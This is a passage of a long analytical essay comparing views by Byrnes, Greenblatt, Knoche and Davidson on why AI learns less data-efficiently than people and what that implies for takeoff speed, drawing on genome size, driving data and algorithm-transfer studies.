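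This would be a fast takeoff without a software intelligence explosion, because Byrnes expects the research to be easy enough for a small human team to finish. He thinks superintelligence will probably appear before anyone has put the new kind of AI to practical use.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes adds that researchers usually get close to a machine-learning method's efficiency limit quickly, but he doesn't consider the history of language models very strong evidence for this.

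### Why the first version might be expensive

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that he expects a weak version of the new method to come first, one that might need 1,000 human lifetimes of computation to match top experts. Someone would train it on a very large cluster, and it would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. On Carlsmith's figures, 1,000 lifetimes come to 10²⁷ operations, ten times the 100-day run in the example above, so the first version would have no spare hardware.

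Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core would be quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet those models took many years of research. He adds that developers could mix imitation into a brain-like system to get useful results earlier, even if the brain doesn't work that way.

Evidence from board games supports Greenblatt's view as well as Byrnes's. Greenblatt notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, with less than a threefold increase in computation. But Greenblatt warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times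 as much computation. A lab with a large compute overhang could supply that at once, while a lab already using its whole cluster would have to wait for more chips.

Byrnes replied that an incomplete brain-like system would do nothing that language models don't already do better, so nobody would count it as an impressive weaker version. He thinks imitation would hinder learning, because someone who automatically repeated everything she heard would learn less than someone who said "huh?" when she didn't understand. He compares language models to the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt answered that this comparison implies that language models will automate a substantial part of human work first. The new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources, rather than suddenly on a few chips.

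Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared, and partial copies should be useful too. Someone replied by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines through a series of working machines, but a modern one copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes expects the first version to be cheap. He thinks researchers will make their toy models efficient before anyone else pays attention, since nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that could take weeks. But a company with a large data centre would have a reason to scale up a promising toy model before making it efficient. Greenblatt's expensive first version therefore seems more likely if a large company is involved early, and Byrnes's cheap one if a small group works alone.

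### Learning a job or being trained for it

Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagreed about whether it matters how an AI acquires a skill. Byrnes says economists expect people to do research and development each time AI enters a new line of work. People who expect language models to reach general intelligence think AI systems will do that research instead. Byrnes thinks the research won't be necessary, because a good enough AI could just learn the job, as a person who wants to become an industrial designer can.

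Greenblatt saw no important difference, because either way some process produces an AI that can do the job. Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant. He would expect people preparing a language model for this to talk about collecting emails and files from many successful restaurant owners, or building a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. No human owner has needed either. Such projects are often slow or expensive, and sometimes the data doesn't exist. But Byrnes agreed that if these projects were always at least as quick and cheap as a sped-up human's learning, the difference wouldn't matter much for takeoff.

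Greenblatt then accepted that the difference was real but still expected it to have little effect on takeoff speed. He thinks a general AI probably wouldn't need a simulator to run a restaurant. For harder tasks, he thinks people would also benefit from preparing training data for themselves, especially if one person could learn a skill and pass it to everyone else. AI developers can pass on skills this way by copying a trained model.

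The disagreement depends on how fast automated researchers could produce training for a new skill. They can write programming exercises and check the answers as fast as their chips allow, but to teach an AI to run a restaurant, they would have to wait to see whether customers come back. A learner that needs ten such trials will be far ahead of one that needs ten thousand, unless the slower learner can practise in thousands of restaurants at once. Much of AI research is programming, so Greenblatt is more likely to be right about the start of a takeoff. Byrnes's distinction matters more for how fast AI would then spread to jobs where results come slowly.

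### A company looking for the algorithm

Investors are now funding research into more efficient ways for AI to learn. In January 2026, the start-up Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026). Harvard Department of Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) says Spector's new lab aims to build models that learn efficiently without massive datasets. The founders take inspiration from biology, as Byrnes does. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that they are considering new loss functions, the formulas that score a model's errors during training. They may even replace gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce those errors.

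According to The Decoder, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. According to TBPN Digest, it claims that models are thousands of times less efficient than people at learning new tasks. These figures are compatible if the first is about learning from scratch and the second is about learning one more skill. The founders also discuss a million-fold improvement in data efficiency, which they hope would make it much easier to adapt AI to particular industries. If models are now a few thousand times worse than people at learning new tasks, a million-fold improvement would make them a few hundred times better than people.

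The company plans to spend most of the money on computing power, so its founders evidently don't expect the search to be cheap. At the commenter's price of $200,000 per human lifetime of computation, $180 million would buy 900 lifetimes. That is enough for a great many full-scale experiments if Byrnes is right about the hardware, but not quite enough for one if the first working version needs 1,000 lifetimes.

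The funding is weak evidence that a breakthrough is close, since a small chance of a very large return can justify an investment. Byrnes hopes attempts to reproduce the brain's algorithm keep failing, at least until people have a much better plan for making such an AI safe.

### Small developers or large ones

In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) found it only partly correct that small developers, who have the least data, would gain the most from a more efficient algorithm. They treat a system's performance as a function *f*(*d*) of the amount of data, *d*, and assume that more data always improves performance but that each addition eventually helps less. In one of their models, a better learning method changes *f*(*d*) to *f*(*a* × *d*), where *a* is greater than 1, so every developer gets the performance that *a* times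 as much data would have given before.

Suppose a small company has a million examples, a large one has 100 million, and a new method multiplies the value of each example by 100. The small company can now do what only the large one could do before, which Tucker and colleagues call the access effect. The large company's system also improves, as if it had 10 billion examples, which they call the performance effect. If a self-driving car becomes safe enough to sell only with the equivalent of a billion examples, the new method allows only the large company to sell one.

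Large companies can also earn more from the same improvement. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that raises user engagement by 5 per cent, which is worth more to a company with more users. In a market where the best product takes nearly all the sales, a method available to everyone doesn't change which company leads, because the company with the most data still has the best product.

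These results assume everyone has the same algorithm. If one small lab kept a much better algorithm secret, it could overtake companies with far more data. In Byrnes's scenario the secret might not last, and once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence. He accepts that the largest developers would have smarter systems, but doubts they would use them to protect everyone else from careless groups. Tucker and colleagues are less certain about the danger. They expect better data efficiency to improve defences as well as give more people the means to do harm, such as making a deepfake from as few as 32 video frames. An automated search for software flaws, for instance, can help an attacker break in or help a developer fix the flaws first.

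Their analysis also leaves out computing power. If learning from less data takes more of it, as people who attribute the gap mainly to prior knowledge and model size expect, the advantage would shift further towards large developers.

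## The view that the gap is mostly prior knowledge and model size

In his *Dissolving* post (2026), Samuel Knoche thinks most of the gap comes from comparing an experienced person with an untrained network. He attributes the rest to the size of the brain and to a few components that language models lack, such as a way to practise inside a learned model of the world. Researchers have built early versions of most of these components, but most save data by using more computing power. He therefore rejects both Byrnes's idea that a gaming chip could train a human-level AI and Bouchard's idea that AGI is far away.

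### What a learner already knows

A learner needs less data if it already considers the right answer likely. If it gives that answer a probability p beforehand, it needs roughly log₂(1/p) bits of evidence to consider the answer as likely as not. That is about 20 bits if p is one in a million and about 3 bits if p is one in eight.

Knoche gives the example of a child who sees a striped, horse-like animal and hears someone call it a zebra. The child already divides the world into objects, animals and actions, so only a few meanings of the word are plausible and one example may be enough. In a network with random parameters, nothing favors linking the word to the animal rather than to the grass behind it.

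Experiments with video games support him. People play much worse when researchers remove the visual cues that show what objects are for. A commenter on the post cites the reverse experiment, in which researchers programmed some human assumptions about objects, physics and goals into a reinforcement learning system, which then mastered Atari-style games with nearly as little practice as people need. Byrnes objected that this system wasn't a deep network, so its success isn't evidence about deep learning. The commenter replied that it still suggests people learn quickly because of their assumptions, not because they have a special way of learning. That seems right for small games, but the researchers wrote the system's assumptions by hand, which doesn't explain how a child gets them.

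### What a genome could hold

One possible source is evolution, which people often describe as humanity's pretraining. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

Patel's June essay gives 3 gigabytes, the size of the genome as a text file with one byte per letter. Either size is far too small to hold a large model. Five trillion parameters at one byte each take up 5 terabytes, almost 7,000 times the 750 megabytes. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses would take 19 terabytes. Infants therefore can't inherit anything like the parameters of a pretrained model.

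The genome does have room for instructions. If only 1 per cent of it described how the brain learns, that would be 7.5 megabytes, equivalent to nearly 200,000 lines of code. Knoche thinks a few hundred lines might be enough to train an AGI. Patel suggests that evolution found good hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers in a network) and good loss functions, and that each person then learns the equivalent of parameters during their lifetime.

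Another candidate is the learning rule, the procedure that changes the connections between neurons. Current networks use backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error. The brain almost certainly uses a different rule, but Knoche doubts it works better. Researchers have proposed many rules that brain cells could plausibly follow, and none beats backpropagation on computer chips. The essayist Gwern makes the same point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Those results are good evidence against the proposed rules but much weaker evidence against the brain's actual rule, which nobody knows. They also don't address Byrnes's main claim, which is about the whole system of learning and planning.

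### Reward functions

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, thinks the genome's main contribution may be its reward and loss functions. He discussed the idea with Patel in the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Pretraining gives a language model a single goal, but Marblestone suspects that evolution gave different parts of the brain many specific goals, which switch on at different ages and so give the child a curriculum.

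He borrows a theory from Byrnes that divides the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, and a steering subsystem of older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. His example is fear of spiders. An innate visual circuit detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body and triggers a flinch, which the brain treats as a penalty. Part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, then learns to predict flinches from whatever the cortex was representing just beforehand. The cortex has meanwhile learned what spiders are, so eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" can cause alarm. The genome needs to specify only the reflex and the predictor, and learning extends the fear response to words and situations that our ancestors never encountered.

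In the interview, Patel compared each such reward to one line of code and imagined a thousand of them. A thousand lines would easily fit in the genome.

Marblestone's evidence comes from maps of cell types in the mouse brain. The steering regions contain thousands of unusual cell types, while the cortex has relatively few and repeats them. One would expect this if genes wire up the rewards in detail and leave the cortex to learn. But the steering regions also control breathing, hunger and body temperature, which may require specialised cells whether or not his theory is right. Marblestone calls the idea a hunch and says he doesn't know how the brain learns so efficiently.

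According to Knoche, Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap and attributes most of it to the learning algorithm. Knoche thinks rewards do contribute. His best evidence is curiosity rewards, which encourage a program to seek unfamiliar situations and have helped AI systems play games where points are rare. However, evolution shaped human drives over hundreds of millions of years, with every animal's life as one trial. Knoche expects developers would have to use computing power to repeat some of that process.

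If Marblestone is right, though, the missing piece might be small, perhaps a thousand lines of code. If adding that code made learning far more efficient, the result would fit Byrnes's sudden takeoff better than Knoche's gradual one. Whether it would do so depends on which lines matter. An AI that does research has no use for a fear of spiders, but it might benefit from curiosity or an urge to learn from people who know more.

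### Practice in the imagination

Knoche thinks the main component language models lack is model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns to predict the results of its actions, then practises inside those predictions. It can also learn again from stored experiences. Dreamer and EfficientZero, two families of game-playing systems, have learned this way from little real play. In RLVR, by contrast, a language model learns only from attempts it has made. Developers have concentrated on tasks such as programming, where trying an action usually takes fewer resources than predicting its result.

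Byrnes replied that imagined practice should count in a comparison with people. AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important. A person who plays chess in her head is hardly paying attention to anything else, so imagining takes time she could have spent gaining real experience.

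At one minute a game for 16 hours a day, 40 million games would take 114 years. Another commenter suggested that people might run such simulations unconsciously and orders of magnitude faster. Byrnes found this implausible, and neither offered a measurement. If Byrnes is right, imagined practice can reduce the real data machines need, but it doesn't explain how people learn from so little.

### Synapses and parameters

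Larger models generally need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain may be comparable to a very large model. Knoche compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, which makes the brain 15 times larger. Patel uses 100 trillion synapses and about 5 trillion parameters, which makes it 20 times larger. The parameter counts are rumours or outside estimates.

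A short life limits how much data a person can learn from, while additional synapses require only energy and space. Knoche argues that this favoured a huge network trained on little data. AI developers have mostly been limited by computing power, so they have trained smaller networks on far more data.

All this depends on treating a synapse as one parameter. Knoche cites an experiment in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, which suggests that brains are equivalent to larger models than the synapse count implies. Gwern notes that many neuroscience results have been interpreted as showing that each synapse is worth thousands of parameters. Byrnes thinks the opposite, because much of what happens in a cell is irrelevant to what the cell computes. Similarly, engineers use 22 parameters to model the physics of a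 transistor, which acts only as a switch in a computer.

Byrnes's estimate that an adult brain stores at most 100 gigabytes of learned information makes the disagreement much larger.

| Assumption | Brain compared with a 10-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Each synapse is worth 1,000 parameters | 15,000 times larger |
| Each synapse is worth one parameter | 15 times larger |
| The brain stores 100 gigabytes, and each parameter takes one byte | 100 times smaller |

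In the last case, size can't explain human efficiency at all. Byrnes concedes that the view of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but he rejects it because people keep learning throughout life, they don't learn by true imitation the way language models do in pretraining, and the cortex's circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers.

Human memory also complicates the size explanation. Gwern points out that GPT-3 could often memorise whole pages of text after one pass in training, and that larger models memorise more. People supposedly have much larger networks, yet few can recite a page they have read once. Gwern's explanation is that the brain has far more connections than it needs and learns in large steps, which loses details but produces better general rules. If so, developers would need to change how they train models as well as make them larger. Gwern proposes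 training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps to find out whether this works.

Results from game-playing systems also suggest that size alone isn't enough. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained a system that beat human scores on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play per game. They used larger networks but needed several other design changes to make the extra size useful. Sokar and Castro (2025) report in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that enlarging networks that learn from images often makes them perform worse. They trace the problem mainly to the connection between the layers that process the image and the layers that follow.

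For language models, Patel calculates from a published scaling law that even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold.

### Learning to drive

These arguments all apply to driving, because people start with years of relevant experience, self-driving companies train their systems in simulation, and the network has to fit in a car. Patel puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours, and Knoche puts it at about 30. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 30 hours is 900 miles.

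By early 2023, Waymo was relying on tens of millions of miles driven on public roads and tens of billions in simulation (Waymo, 2023). Its cars had driven just over a million miles with only passengers aboard. Waymo (2026) reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of June. Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*, a Hindi news report from November 2026, says Tesla's cars have driven 18 billion miles with the company's driving system on and a person supervising, about 40 per cent of them in cities.

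The table converts these distances to hours at 30 miles an hour, taking "tens of" to mean 50. The last column uses the 93,000 hours that a sixteen-year-old has been awake.

| Experience | Hours | Multiple of 30 hours' practice | Multiple of 16 waking years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, public roads, early 2023 | 1.7 million | 56,000 | 18 |
| Waymo, simulation, early 2023 | 1.7 billion | 56 million | 18,000 |
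| Waymo, fully autonomous, to June 2026 | 9 million | 300,000 | 96 |
| Tesla, supervised, to November 2026 | 600 million | 20 million | 6,400 |

The first row is probably the fairest measure of the real driving Waymo needed before its cars could carry passengers without a driver. Counting the teenager's earlier life reduces that gap from 56,000-fold to 18-fold. Patel says a gap of three to four orders of magnitude remains after this adjustment, but that is true only when counting Waymo's simulated miles or Tesla's supervised ones. By Byrnes's reasoning about imagined chess, the simulated miles should count. Tesla's total is harder to interpret because it measures how far the cars drove, not how much of that driving Tesla used for training.

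The teenager and the cars also differ in skill. A teenager with 30 hours of practice is a beginner, while Waymo says its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers across five urban areas. Rare dangers may take many miles to encounter, so a company that wants its cars to beat experienced drivers has reason to collect far more data than a beginner needs.

Knoche doesn't think the companies lack a world model, since both already train in simulated worlds. He thinks the car's computer is the main limit. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most

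16 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 4 bits per parameter = 32 billion parameters.

That is about 4,700 times fewer than the brain's synapses. Developers typically run leading language models on a group of chips with about 70 times the car's memory. If driving follows the same scaling laws as language, a network small enough for the car needs much more data to make up for its size, and may eventually stop improving.

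Tesla's record fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Elon Musk estimated that safe unsupervised driving might take roughly 10 billion miles of data, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). The fleet has since driven well beyond that distance. Fred Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year.

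Tesla's taxis have driven much less. Amar Ujala reports that by 24 November the company had counted about 6 million miles without a safety monitor in the car. Eight days later Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether that included supervised driving. Waymo's safety record suggests that an onboard computer can be enough to drive well, at least in the places where Waymo operates. Knoche gives a memory figure only for Tesla, so Waymo's computers may have more memory.

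### Eighteen years of experience and thirty hours of practice

Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's 30 hours with Waymo's miles is unfair. To make it fair, he would give any known general learning algorithm the equivalent of the teenager's 18 years to explore virtual worlds, play Minecraft, watch videos and read, and then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes says no existing algorithm would then learn to drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

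Knoche concedes that researchers still lack a few ideas, especially about how to train a world model that can be continually updated and used in new situations. But he doubts the method would be so much easier, partly because the resulting network might not fit in a car and partly because he expects the missing ideas to require more computation. He gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero, with over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. If that means driving around the clock, it comes to 17,500 hours, which is almost 600 times the teenager's practice but less than a fifth of the time a sixteen-year-old has been awake.

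Nobody appears to have tried Byrnes's experiment with a network the size of the brain, so its absence doesn't prove that known algorithms would fail. The cost depends on how one counts a childhood. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. For 150 trillion parameters and 95 billion tokens, which is one picture a second up to the age of eighteen, that gives

6 × 1.5 × 10¹⁴ × 9.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

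This is only about four times the computation estimated for GPT-4, so a large AI company could afford it. The *Dissolving* post counts 600 trillion tokens by age twelve, and at that count the same network would need over 6,000 times as much computation. Byrnes's argument that somebody would have done it already is therefore much stronger if a coarse record of childhood is enough.

### Skills added after pretraining

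Prior knowledge is a good explanation for why a network that starts with random parameters learns slowly. It is less convincing for a language model that has already read more than any person but, as Patel objects, still needs many expert examples to learn each new skill.

One possible reply is that a model's prior may not suit the new task. Training on text gives a model a lot of information about how people describe driving or office work, but much less about how to do either. But if every case of slow learning counts as evidence of a missing prior, no result could show that the learning method is at fault. A fairer test would measure how quickly a model learns skills close to ones it already has.

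Patel's example, learning another programming language, does poorly on that test because models are good at picking up such things in context. Gwern lists learning an unknown language from a book among the tasks on which networks seem about as efficient as people. Patel's objection is stronger for skills that take months of practice. These don't fit in a prompt, so the model has to store them in its parameters, and developers use many examples to get it to do that. Knoche expects researchers to add continual learning, among other components, so that models keep learning after training and retain what they learn. No one has yet shown that this works across the range of tasks people do. One commenter said the problem is still unsolved, comparing its status to that of transformers 20 years before anyone published the design.

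Like Patel, Knoche thinks cheap copying would let AI automate many jobs even if machines always needed 100 times as much data as people to learn. He estimates that training an AGI would take at least a thousand times more computing power than the best consumer chip can provide, so governments could still control access to it by tracking large clusters of chips. He is less sure about running a finished AGI, which might fit on a home computer but probably couldn't improve itself much there.

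His account of the data gap removes one reason to expect an undiscovered algorithm, but not Byrnes's main reason for expecting training to take little compute, which is his low estimate of how much the brain computes.

Larger models should help settle how much size matters. One commenter expects hardware that can handle a quadrillion parameters, nearly seven times the brain's synapse count, to be widely available in three to five years. If models that large still needed hundreds of experts for each new skill, it would be hard to argue that the cause was too few parameters.

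## The view that automated AI researchers will close the gap

Tom Davidson expects AI systems to close the data gap themselves, whether its cause is size, prior knowledge or a missing algorithm. Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, and wrote its essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (8 September 2026). He accepts that with today's algorithms, AI companies might need years or decades to collect enough examples to automate the whole economy. But he expects them to automate AI research first. The automated researchers would then develop an algorithm that can learn a job from no more data than a person needs.

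Davidson divides this future into three phases. First, companies keep scaling up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. Then a software intelligence explosion takes place inside data centres. Finally, AI learns thousands of jobs across the economy. He expects the phases to overlap. Companies could run short of data at any point, and he distinguishes between needing more of the same kind of data (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality) and examples of skills missing from the data (coverage).

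### Automating AI research

Davidson admits that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, a phase he has studied less than the others. Limited text already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs. Companies also have plenty of code but few records of how good researchers decide which experiments to run. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job.

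That could be slow. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how engineers at the start-up Mechanize each spend about a week building an environment to fix one observed failure in a model. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise is the main limit (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*). For instance, to train models to resist malicious instructions, he needs experts in attacking models, and few are available to hire.

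Davidson starts the explosion at what he calls AI-human parity. A company reaches it when it would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, who could use no AI developed after 2020. AI could get there while still learning less efficiently than people, because it would have more copies, work faster and know more. People would keep doing the parts of the research for which there is little data. In a footnote, Forethought gives a rough estimate of the effect. If AI increases the amount of thinking that goes into research tenfold, and thinking accounts for half of progress while computing power accounts for the rest, software progress speeds up by

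10^0.5 ≈ 3 times,

and AI progress overall by about 2 times.

One reader of the essay objected that an accelerating explosion might be impossible before AI learns about as efficiently as people. A researcher's judgement has to keep up with a changing field, and there is always the least data about the newest findings. If so, companies would need the better learning algorithm before the explosion that is supposed to produce it. Human researchers could supply the judgement at first, as Davidson suggests, but they would struggle once thousands of AI systems were changing the field every week.

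### Methods that nobody has written about

Davidson recognises part of this problem and calls it a paradigm tax. Current models understand the Transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code about it, as well as the original paper. When AI invents a technique of similar importance, no comparable material will exist. A few AI-written papers won't replace it, because a model that learns inefficiently needs to see an idea in many different contexts. AI might therefore be worse than people at using the techniques it invents, even if it matches them on the ones it inherited.

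A company could have its AI write the missing text, though Davidson notes that models often learn less well from synthetic text than from human text. The company could also improve the learning algorithm or let models learn more from their prompts. If these options cost too much, the company might avoid promising new methods, which would slow progress too. A new learning algorithm could be especially expensive, since the AI would have to understand it before it could benefit from it.

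Davidson expects AI to eventually become much better than people at mastering new methods. When a technique is only a month old, no person has much experience with it, but thousands of AI copies could read everything about it and practise in parallel.

### Data better than human work

Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that companies can easily get from human experts or their work. Developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying people for better examples. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models for training. These methods rely on knowledge that people already have, so they can't raise the quality of data much beyond the level of the best experts.

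To get data that is better than human level, developers need AI to make it. AI can spend a long time on a problem and produce a better answer than it could give quickly, and developers can then train the next model to give such answers at once. AI can also practise on tasks that nobody has solved but whose answers a program can check. People already build some environments with such tasks, so Davidson doesn't expect data quality to stop improving at human level, but he expects each improvement to take more thought and computing power. He adds that companies have been approaching the human-level limit in many fields for some time, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the limit probably has only a small effect.

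He is less worried about the quantity of data, because forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate improvements that let developers get the same performance from less computing power and less data, and because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. He treats a shortage of computing power as a separate problem. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he explained why he wasn't convinced that such a shortage would prevent the explosion. He now says it very plausibly could if many new methods only help in larger training runs.

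### Why slower steps could still accelerate

Both data problems make each step of progress harder, but acceleration depends on how long each step takes compared with the one before. In Davidson's example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data shortages made each step take 50 per cent longer, the steps would take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total would rise from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step would still take a quarter as long as the first.

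He thinks the handicap should stay about the same because AI lacks the same help at each step. Once AI has passed the best human experts, it can't get better data from them, however far ahead it is. Similarly, no new method starts with a large body of human writing about it. He also thinks the paradigm tax could disappear once AI can learn new methods from a few examples.

The argument works best after human data has lost all its value. While the data is still losing value, each step gets less help from it than the one before, so the handicap grows. Most of the old tutorials would still be useful after one new technique, but far fewer would be after ten. Checking might also get harder, because experts can judge a research plan that is slightly better than their own, but a plan far beyond them may take a long experiment to test.

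The more strongly the explosion was accelerating, the more the handicap could grow without stopping the acceleration. In Davidson's example, acceleration would stop only if the handicap made the step to superintelligence take 6 months, six times as long as it would otherwise. But if each step would otherwise take 90 per cent as long as the one before, a handicap that grew by 12 per cent a step would be enough to stop the acceleration.

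Davidson also describes the opposite case, in which progress would accelerate more than the past trend suggests. Data might get gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. This would already have been slowing past progress by a growing amount, and the slowdown would stop growing once AI passed the ceiling. He thinks the difficulty is more likely to change abruptly, because making new data is a different kind of work from collecting what experts already know.

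### Four routes to learning like a person

By the end of the explosion, Davidson expects AI to learn at least as efficiently as people. He suggests four ways to get there:

- **Better training algorithms.** People show that efficient learning is possible. Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will match them, partly because it is unclear how much language models have improved in this respect.
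- **In-context learning.** Models already learn much faster from a prompt than in training. To learn a whole job this way, he thinks, they would need "neuralese", which means keeping their intermediate thoughts as numbers instead of words. The parameters would then hold a procedure for learning, and the context would hold the new skill.
- **Synthetic data.** AI could turn a few real examples into many practice examples, or practise in a simulation.
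- **New paradigms.** If current methods reach a limit, companies could have many AI researchers search for a different approach at once.

Byrnes's objection that imagined practice should count in comparisons with people doesn't affect the case for synthetic data, because Davidson only needs to reduce the amount of real data, and computing power would make up for the rest. The search for new paradigms could produce the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects, but Reed told Transformer that even very good automated researchers probably won't be as good at finding new paradigms.

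### Whether a learning algorithm transfers

A very efficient learning algorithm would be of limited use if it worked only on the digital tasks used to develop it. Davidson replies that this concern comes from confusing a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm mastered both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, but people also use it for string theory. So an AI that knows nothing about nursing might still have a learning algorithm that works for nursing.

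AlphaZero and the Transformer show that an algorithm can learn in a new field, but not that it can do so from little data. AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games, and robots still fail at open-ended tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations, as Patel points out. Human learning is a better example because people stay efficient when they change fields. But if Knoche is right, much of that efficiency comes from what a person already knows, so it isn't clear evidence about the learning algorithm either.

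Davidson also picked well-known successes. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer and found that many brought no improvement in its setting. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2026) trained 19 newer variants and an unmodified baseline on the same English text. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two variants were clearly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, and five were clearly worse. One of the two better variants then failed in all three attempts to train it at 3 billion parameters.

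These failures are a reason not to judge transfer by famous algorithms, but they don't refute Davidson. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every variant, and some might have worked with different settings. Most of the changes were also minor, and their original gains could have come from chance or careful tuning. Chance or tuning would be unlikely to explain a thousandfold reduction in the data an algorithm needs.

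A fairer test is to develop an algorithm on some tasks and then try it on others, as researchers at DeepMind have done with reinforcement learning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a learning rule that a computer found using only toy environments. The rule also worked on Atari games, though the paper claims only "non-trivial" performance. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) reports that this rule still did worse in unfamiliar environments, and describes a way of choosing training levels that led to much better results on Atari.

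In later work, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) developed a learning rule called DiscoRL. Many game-playing agents learned with the same rule, and the researchers repeatedly adjusted it to make the agents perform better. They developed one version on 57 Atari games and found that it also worked on two unfamiliar collections of games. They then developed a second version with those collections added to the training set, and tested both versions on three more games, including NetHack. The rule improved as the number and variety of training environments grew.

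This is close to Davidson's proposed strategy of developing an algorithm on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones, and repeating until it transfers well. The result is good evidence that the strategy can work across games. But DiscoRL only matched or beat existing reinforcement learning algorithms, which is a much lower standard than learning like a person, and the researchers tested it entirely on a computer.

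### From digital tasks to physical ones

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) write in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that moving a reinforcement learning algorithm from video games to robotics usually takes substantial effort, expertise and computing power, because researchers have to adjust its settings. Their own algorithm, the third version of Dreamer, used one fixed group of settings and beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. Researchers can evidently get more transfer by aiming for it. However, a simulated robot, unlike a real one, never wears out and can be restarted as often as necessary.

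Davidson argues that AI companies are in a much better position than evolution, which did not select people for mathematics or office work. Companies can measure whether an algorithm transfers and keep improving it. But human learning evolved in the physical world, and people later applied it to symbols. Davidson's argument requires an algorithm to transfer in the opposite direction, from symbols and simulations to the physical world, and the human example gives little evidence about whether that would work.

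Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful when people target it. He points out that project maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that AI graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in their much simpler comparison. One variant's prediction error was only 2.4 per cent higher than the baseline's, but its average score on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning was 16 percentage points lower.

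Davidson would include some real tasks in the tests. AI companies can easily do this for programming and AI research, where they could learn within hours whether a new algorithm helps. For building a factory or treating a long illness, each check could take months or years, so the companies would have to rely on the digital tests for longer before finding out whether they were misleading.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

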